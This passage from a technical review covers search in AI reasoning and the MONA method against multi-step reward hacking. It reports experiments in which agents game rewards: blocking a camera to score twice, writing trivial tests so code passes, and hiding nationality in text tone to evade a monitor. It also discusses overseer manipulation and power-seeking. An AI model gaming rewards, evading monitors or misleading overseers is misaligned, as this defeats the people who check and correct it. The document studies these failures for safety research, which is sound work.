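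Studies usually find that guided search loses its lead over repeated sampling as the number of samples grows. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that guided search starts ahead and keeps improving with more samples, but more slowly than repeated sampling. In one case, search with an outcome-trained scorer fell behind at 4 samples and was about 20% behind at 32. The effect was stronger on harder problems, where better guidance would be most useful.

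Huang and colleagues report a case in which accuracy was lower with more search. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen3-32B with a process reward model solved 33.3% of the problems with beam search and 16.0% with tree search, which used nearly twice as much text. The two searches differ in more than size, and the contest has only 30 problems, so this doesn't prove that the extra search caused the drop.

### Sampling with backtracking

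Rohatgi and colleagues propose a sampler called VGB that can undo its choices. It moves through the tree of unfinished answers, and at each prefix it may add a step or delete the last one. The weight for adding a step is the model's probability for that step times the score of the longer prefix. The weight for deleting is the score of the current prefix. The sampler also stays where it is half the time because the proof requires it.

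Suppose the current prefix has a score of 0.2 and two possible next steps, each with a probability of 50%. If the longer prefixes score 0.3 and 0.1, the weights for adding a step are 0.15 and 0.05, and the weight for deleting one is 0.2. When the sampler moves, it deletes a step half the time. If both longer prefixes score only 0.05, the weights for adding fall to 0.025 each, and it deletes a step 80% of the time. The sampler therefore backtracks more often when the longer prefixes score lower on average than the current one, which also helps when scores arrive a step late.

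Under this rule, the sampler in the long run crosses each link between a prefix and a longer one equally often in both directions, at a rate set by the longer prefix's score and its probability under the model. A finished answer has only one such link, so how often the sampler visits it, relative to other finished answers, depends only on the model's probability for that answer and its final reward. Wrong scores for unfinished answers can slow the sampler down, but they don't change these proportions.

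The main guarantee assumes that the final reward is exact and that every earlier score is within a constant factor of the true value. Finished answers then appear in proportions as close as desired to the right ones, and the accuracy doesn't get worse as answers get longer. The number of moves needed grows roughly with the square of the answer's length. The sampler may stop on an unfinished answer and have to run again, so the total computation in this version grows roughly with the cube of the length. A simple change would reduce that to the square, which is still much more computation than writing an answer once from start to finish.

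A weaker guarantee allows scores that are accurate only on average and doesn't require an exact final reward. The sampler then gives most good answers probabilities that aren't much too low, but the number of moves in the proof grows with the fifth power of the length.

Rohatgi and colleagues tested VGB on small tasks. In one, completing strings of balanced brackets, no setting of either of two common step-by-step methods beat VGB on both accuracy and variety. In another, a language model with 0.5 billion parameters wrote test cases for a simple Python function. VGB came closer than step-by-step sampling to the right mix of test-case lengths, with an error of 69.8 against 92.2. VGB generally needed more computation, and all the tasks were much easier than competition maths.

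### DeepSeek-R1 and formal proofs

In its January 2025 report on the reasoning model R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek listed process reward models and tree search among its unsuccessful attempts. It gave several reasons for dropping process reward models. General reasoning is hard to divide into small steps, which Wang and colleagues cite as their reason for using fixed blocks. It is also hard to judge whether an intermediate step is right, and a model trained against a learned scorer learns to raise its score without reasoning better.

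DeepSeek tried using tree search to train R1, much as AlphaZero learns from its own searches. Text has far more possible continuations than a chess position, so DeepSeek limited how far the search could expand each node, but this left the search stuck on mediocre solutions. DeepSeek also struggled to train a scorer that was accurate enough at each step. It instead trained R1 mainly on whether the final answers were right.

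These results concern training. The report accepted that process reward models can help rank answers or guide a search, and that tree search with a trained scorer can improve answers when the model is in use. *KARL* likewise trains its agents on the results of complete attempts and uses the step scorer only after training.

Tree search is more natural in formal theorem proving, where a program such as Lean checks every proof. The state is the list of statements still to prove, and an action is a command that simplifies a statement or splits it into parts. The checker rejects invalid commands at once and accepts a finished proof only if it is correct. It can't determine whether a half-finished proof will lead to a complete one, so the search still needs a learned leaf value.

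HyperTree Proof Search, a 2022 system from Meta, estimates the chance of proving each remaining statement and multiplies the estimates when a proof needs all of them. For example, two statements with chances of 0.8 and 0.5 give a leaf value of 0.4. AlphaProof, a 2024 system from DeepMind, predicts how many more commands a proof needs. Unlike a plain estimate of success, this score favours short proofs.

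An exact final check limits the damage from an overrated leaf. In the 42-or-36 example, one high score could produce a wrong answer, but in a theorem prover the same error only wastes time, because the checker rejects false proofs. Wei and colleagues likewise conclude that tree search works best when a system can check final answers reliably, as in maths and programming. The 10–40% gains they cite for such tasks are over a single answer written without search, which is a much weaker baseline than a vote among many answers.

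A proof checker helps plain sampling as much as it helps guided search. If a model writes a correct complete proof 1% of the time, there is a 99% chance that 500 attempts will include at least one, and the checker will find it without any vote or leaf value. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (2025) largely uses this method, writing whole proofs and checking them with Lean. Guided search does better when sampling almost never produces a correct proof, provided its leaf values can measure progress on unfinished proofs.

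## Whether a depth limit makes an agent short-sighted

A limit on search depth doesn't limit the time horizon of the leaf values. If those values come from a critic trained on outcomes, a developer who allows an agent only two steps of search may not be able to explain its actions from those two steps alone.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses a small gridworld called Camera Dropbox to study reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. The agent is meant to push one box into a hole. Pushing a box in gives a reward of 1, and any other step gives −0.01. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with a box, the episode continues and the agent can score twice.

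Suppose the intended route takes six steps, for a total of 0.95, while blocking the camera and scoring twice takes 25 steps, for a total of 1.77. A planner searches two steps without discounting. An outcome-trained critic that has learned from both kinds of episode assigns 1.79 to the leaf on the way to the camera. The plan's total is −0.02 + 1.79 = 1.77, so the planner heads for the camera, although the second score comes 23 steps after the search ends. Anyone inspecting the search will find two moves and a value of 1.79, with no explanation of the value. They could work it out in a gridworld, but they might not be able to in a task like running a business.

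This foresight reaches only as far as the training outcomes. If every training episode stopped after 20 steps and the developers ignored any later rewards, no training result would include the second score. Shortening the training episodes can therefore restrict the agent in a way that shortening the search can't. But if the training targets end with the critic's own estimate of later rewards, the horizon can extend past the cutoff.

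The critic also learns only from its training data. If no training episode included a blocked camera, nothing in that data shows that blocking the camera increases reward. This is weak protection against such hacks, because agents explore as they learn, and a hack that an agent finds once by accident becomes part of the data.

Even a critic with a limited horizon can have lasting effects. If the critic learned from month-long outcomes that extra money or computer access helps within the month, the agent has a reason to acquire them and will still have them when the month ends.

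### Replacing outcomes with a forecast

*MONA*, a blog post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah about their paper, distinguishes two ways in which training can give an agent foresight. Ordinary reinforcement learning does so through optimisation, by adjusting each action according to the rewards that came later. The reward itself can also do so, if the person who sets it gives more for actions that seem useful for the future. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), gives the agent foresight only through the reward.

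Ordinary training looks for the action that maximises the immediate reward plus the expected sum of all later rewards. MONA looks for the action a in state s that maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the approval, a forecast by an overseer (a person or another model) of how much the action will improve later prospects. The sum includes no later rewards, so this amounts to training with γ = 0 on a reward that contains a forecast.

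In Camera Dropbox, an overseer who expects the agent to push a box into the hole sees no use in a step towards the camera, so they give it less approval than a step towards the box. The overseer doesn't need to know that blocking the camera lets the agent score again. Most other remedies for reward hacking require someone to notice the bad behaviour first.

Farquhar and colleagues state the difference as a theorem about causal influence diagrams, which are graphs with arrows from an agent's decision to whatever it affects. An agent has a control incentive on a quantity if a path of arrows leads from its decision, through that quantity, to a reward credited to that decision in training. Under ordinary training, such a path runs through every later state to every later reward, so the agent has an incentive to control all of them. MONA credits a decision with only the immediate reward and the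 approval, so the agent has a control incentive on these two and on the state its action produces, but on no later state or reward.

The theorem doesn't rule out manipulation, because an agent with an incentive to control its approval has a reason to mislead the overseer. The theorem also assumes that no arrow leads from later states to the approval. If the overseer waits to see what happens before giving approval, that arrow exists and the agent again has an incentive to control later states.

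### Results in three environments

In their main comparisons, Farquhar and colleagues trained agents with ordinary reinforcement learning and with MONA on the same rewards. The only difference was whether later rewards affected the training of earlier actions.

In the programming environment, a language model (Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash) writes ten tests for a problem and then writes code to pass them. Another model rates whether the tests are valid and correct, but it isn't instructed to check whether they cover the problem. The first model is rewarded for the share of its own tests that its code passes. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as several with the same expected output, and code that did little more than pass them. The measured reward was high, but the code did badly on tests the model hadn't seen. With MONA, the measured reward was lower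 and the code was better.

An example with invented ratings shows how this happens. Suppose thorough tests get a rating of 0.95 and the code passes 70% of them, while trivial tests get 0.90 and the code passes them all. The rating has a tenth of the weight of the code reward. In ordinary training, the total reward is 0.095 + 0.70 = 0.795 for thorough tests and 0.090 + 1 = 1.09 for trivial ones, so training favours trivial tests. MONA trains the test-writing step on the rating alone, which gives 0.095 for thorough tests and 0.090 for trivial ones, so it favours thorough tests.

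MONA's advantage here depends on the small difference between those ratings. Filan (2025), interviewing David Lindner about the method for the podcast AXRP, pointed out that trivial tests can be correct, so rating correctness alone wouldn't discourage them. Lindner replied that the rating model probably also gives higher ratings to more comprehensive tests, as a human would. He and his colleagues hadn't tried a version that rewarded only correctness.

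In the loan environment, the model rewrites an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the applicant based only on the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality always predicts the right decision, while cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality in the rewritten text.

Ordinary training produced a model that avoided the penalty but still made better decisions than were possible without the nationality. It hid the nationality in the tone of the text. For a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it described the finances favourably. For an English applicant with the same figures, it stressed how little money was left. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on the applications, this model's score fell sharply. The MONA model's score didn't change, and its decisions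 were about as good as possible without the nationality.

With Camera Dropbox, Farquhar and colleagues could run longer episodes and test horizons between one step and the whole episode. They took approval from the values of a policy that behaves as intended. One-step training then produced the intended behaviour, but training over a long enough horizon taught the agent to block the camera. When they added random noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. Even with a lot of noise, they could find a horizon long enough for good performance but too short for the agent to learn to block the camera.

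### When approval depends on outcomes

A forecast can be wrong, so checking what an action leads to before approving it might seem better. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan environment. After the model rewrote an application, a frozen copy of a model read the text and made the decision. The reward for that decision became the approval for the rewritten text. Training still optimised only one step, and because the frozen copy made the decision, the model could not increase its reward by cooperating with its own later decisions.

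The hack came back. The model learned to encode the nationality in the tone of the text, and the frozen copy responded to the tone without being trained to. Changing the nationality on the applications once again changed the decisions.

Suppose the frozen copy decides correctly 70% of the time from a neutral text. A slightly negative tone makes it more likely to reject, and a positive tone more likely to accept. If the model matches the tone to the nationality, the frozen copy might decide correctly 85% of the time. The slanted text then gets 0.15 more approval on average. One-step training is enough to teach the slant, without any planning across two steps, because the reward for the first step already includes the outcome of the second.

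The frozen copy works like a rollout at a leaf, and a one-step learner that maximises the rollout's result will favour whatever makes the rollout succeed. The experiment shows that one-step optimisation can't prevent hacks by itself, but it covers only one environment with two steps, so it doesn't establish how often they return.

For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues exclude step labels based on a step's observed consequences. This excludes labels like those in *Math-Shepherd*, which depend on whether sampled completions reach the right answer. A person labeling a step may also consider its future consequences, but the label qualifies as a forecast if the person gives it without seeing the outcome. Many process reward models therefore don't meet MONA's conditions, even though they score one step at a time. Acceptable labels alone don't prevent reward hacking, since the ordinary agents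 in the main comparisons had the same step-by-step rewards as the MONA agents and still learned to hack.

The boundary between a forecast and an outcome is gradual. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

| How the overseer arrives at the approval | What could still earn undeserved approval |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Actions that only seem to help the overseer's own plan |
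| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Actions that look more useful than they are |
| Relies on a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | Hacks that the predictor foresees but doesn't report |
| Finishes the task in a simulator or in reality and checks the result | Actions that steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| Has the agent finish the task in a simulator | Any hack that works in the simulator |
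| Has the agent finish the task in reality | Any hack that ordinary training would find |

The main experiments used the kind of approval in the second row, and the frozen copy corresponds to the fourth row. The prediction market in the third row doesn't use an observed outcome, but it can fail in a similar way. In the loan environment, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would see only the high prediction and approve.

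A more accurate forecast can therefore be more dangerous. Filan and Lindner agree that in the extreme case, where the approval equals the expected total reward after each action, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. Filan argues that an overseer with an intermediate amount of knowledge is the worst. An overseer who can't foresee that a hack will lead to high reward has no reason to approve of it, and one who foresees both the reward and the bad method disapproves. But one who foresees the reward and not the method approves of the hack. Lindner accepts the argument but considers this last case less likely than either of the others.

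Filan gives the example of an agent that hands its work to another optimiser, such as a computer program or a company. The overseer can be confident that the optimiser will meet its target without being able to tell how. Lindner replied that approving such an action lets the outcome influence the approval early, and that whoever designs the approval must prevent this. He had no general method for preventing it.

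It may be acceptable to let the overseer see some real results of the agent's actions. In the comments on the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues, Shah suggests showing the overseer an action's immediate result, such as the web page that a click opens, mostly because this seems safe to him and should help avoid simple mistakes.

### How far the comparison with leaf values holds

MONA's objective has the same form as the score of a one-step plan, with the approval in place of the discounted leaf value. Two of Farquhar and colleagues' theorems match results for planners. If the approval equals the expected optimal value of the next state, MONA finds an optimal policy, just as a one-step search with V* does. If the approval equals the next state's value under an expert's policy, the MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. Both theorems define success by the given reward, so they don't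 guarantee good behavior if that reward is flawed.

The paper also describes a version that optimises the rewards of the next several steps plus the approval for the action after them, which resembles a deeper search with an overseer's forecast at the leaf. In Camera Dropbox, this version is nearly the same as such a search, because the agent computes its policy by backing up values step by step. Rewards beyond the window can still have an indirect effect, since they influence how the agent acts on later steps inside the window. The same problem arises when a short-horizon critic evaluates a far-sighted policy.

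MONA differs from a leaf value because it limits only what training rewards, whereas a leaf value guides an agent's choices while it acts. A language model trained with MONA can still reason many steps ahead before it acts, and a network can learn to look ahead internally, as Leela's did. A developer could also add a deep search to a MONA-trained agent. If that search looked for sequences of actions that lead to high approval, it could find actions that cause the overseer to make mistakes later, even though one-step training gave the agent no reason to take them.

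### A learned approver

The approval in Camera Dropbox was computed from a well-behaved policy's exact values, which nobody has for a realistic task. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) instead computes approval from two classifiers trained on sampled steps. One predicts the probability that an episode will show the intended behaviour, and the other predicts the probability of a hack. The approval is the difference between the two probabilities.

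| Training | Episodes with the hack | Episodes with intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approver | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from results the original researchers released, so they aren't an independent replication. Only the last row comes from Heath's own training runs, and that agent failed at the task in most episodes.

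Heath thinks this agent was under-trained. It trained for 1,536 steps, about 30 full-length episodes, compared with roughly a million steps in the original experiment. Most of his configurations also used a single random seed. An agent that can rarely push a box into the hole has little opportunity to do it twice, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that the learned approver is safe. Longer training could improve the intended behaviour or bring the hack back.

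The classifiers also needed training examples that identified the hack. MONA is meant for situations where the overseer can't recognise the hack, so even a successful result with this approver would have left that case untested.

### Arguments about myopic training

Farquhar and colleagues credit the underlying idea to Paul Christiano, who proposed "approval-directed agents" in 2014. Such an agent takes the actions its overseer would rate highly, instead of pursuing a goal of its own. In *Arguments Against Myopic Training* (2020), Richard Ngo questioned the benefits of myopic training, which scores each action only by immediate feedback.

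Ngo argues that myopic training doesn't have to produce short-sighted reasoning. If the overseer's feedback accurately reflects long-term consequences, an agent has to work out those consequences to predict which action will score best. He also shows that any approval can be converted into an ordinary reward that favours the same actions. If M(s, a) is the approval for an action and s′ is the state that follows, the reward is

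M(s, a) − γ · (highest approval available in s′)

Suppose an action has an approval of 6, the best action in the next state has an approval of 5, and γ is 0.9. The reward is then 6 − 0.9 × 5 = 1.5. An ordinary agent values the next state at 5, so it adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to the reward and gets back to 6. With perfect optimisation, long-horizon training on this reward and myopic training on the approval lead to the same behaviour.

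Defenders of myopic training accept both points but expect different consequences when the feedback contains mistakes. A simple reward with a small error can encourage an agent to gather resources or avoid correction, because these help with almost any long-term goal. A small error in approval is more likely to encourage one odd action. Ngo responds that an overseer who approves of actions because they should lead to, say, more berries will also approve of gathering power if that leads to more berries. The defenders answer that the overseer would see the agent trying to seize power and disapprove. The two sides therefore disagree partly about whether people can judge actions without predicting their results.

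Ngo also believes manipulation can survive. In an example that Filan takes from him, an AI system writes the first paragraph of a book. The overseer imagines the finished book, expects it to sell well, and approves, without realising that the book will be propaganda for AI. Lindner concedes that a policy like this could be optimal under MONA, but he claims that training is less likely to find it, because the first steps of a hack usually look strange or useless to a person, and nothing later makes up for the low approval.

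Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA comes with no guarantees. The first steps of a hack may happen to look best to the overseer. An agent may also have learned goals that differ from its reward, and could choose an action now that commits its later selves to those goals. MONA's training doesn't prevent such a choice, though it doesn't reward it.

MONA does not prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming environment, the model sometimes wrote code that checked for each test input and returned the expected answer. With a penalty on long code, this no longer increased the reward. The argument for MONA is that such hacks are easier to detect and do less damage than hacks spread over many steps. This holds only if the developer keeps each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate. Even then, a highly capable agent might do serious harm in a very small step.

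The other drawback is lower performance, since an overseer can't reward a good action without seeing why it is good. Farquhar and colleagues cite move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. They think MONA would have made such a move difficult or impossible to learn. Filan is less sure, because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. He considers some later discoveries about Go openings better examples, because players understood those moves only after following the play for about ten more moves.

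Lindner expects MONA agents could still become much better than people at some tasks, because judging an idea is often easier than having it. He says he often recognises a student's research proposal as excellent though he wouldn't have thought of it himself. Filan suggests measuring how much performance MONA loses by training a Go program with approval from a program that plays like a good amateur. The theorem about experts implies that the trained program would be at least as strong as the amateur, but how much stronger is an open question. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking.

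### Four ways to score what lies past the cutoff

The table compares four sources of leaf values for an agent that searches two steps. The last column applies them to the Camera Dropbox example, where the intended route takes six steps and the hack takes 25. The fixed-horizon critic covers ten steps beyond the two searched.

| Leaf value | How far the agent looks | Capability | Remaining risk | Camera Dropbox |
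|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2 steps | Poor unless rewards come quickly | Harm after the cutoff, which the agent ignores | No basis for a first move |
| Fixed-horizon critic | At most 12 steps, if later rewards don't shape the policy it evaluates | Good if the task fits in the window | Hacks that fit in the window and harm beyond it | Pushes in one box |
| Overseer's forecast | As far as the overseer can foresee | Limited by what the overseer can recognise as useful | Misleading the overseer, one-step hacks, and outcomes that leak into the forecast | Pushes in one box |
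| Outcome-trained critic | To the end of the training outcomes | Highest where the training data are good | Long plans that nobody understands and that exploit flaws in the reward | Blocks the camera |

A short horizon removes the incentive both to plan for distant gains and to avoid distant harm. The simulated truck that planned one step ahead with no terminal cost had no long-term aims, but it still crashed in most episodes.

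The fixed-horizon critic works in this example only because the hack takes longer than the task. With two steps of search, the critic must cover at least four further steps for the agent to find the intended route, and the agent switches to the hack once the critic covers 23. A developer who doesn't know about the hack can't know how long the critic's horizon can be before the agent switches. If the hack were quicker than the intended route, no horizon would be long enough for the task but too short for the hack.

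An overseer's forecast avoids this problem, because the overseer doesn't have to know how long a hack would take, or even that one exists. But the developer has to keep outcomes out of the forecast, which becomes harder as overseers rely more on simulations and learned predictors. Adding a few steps of search to the forecast can make up for an overseer's rough judgement, as it did for the noisy approvals in Camera Dropbox, but each added step also brings the search depth closer to the length of the shortest hack.
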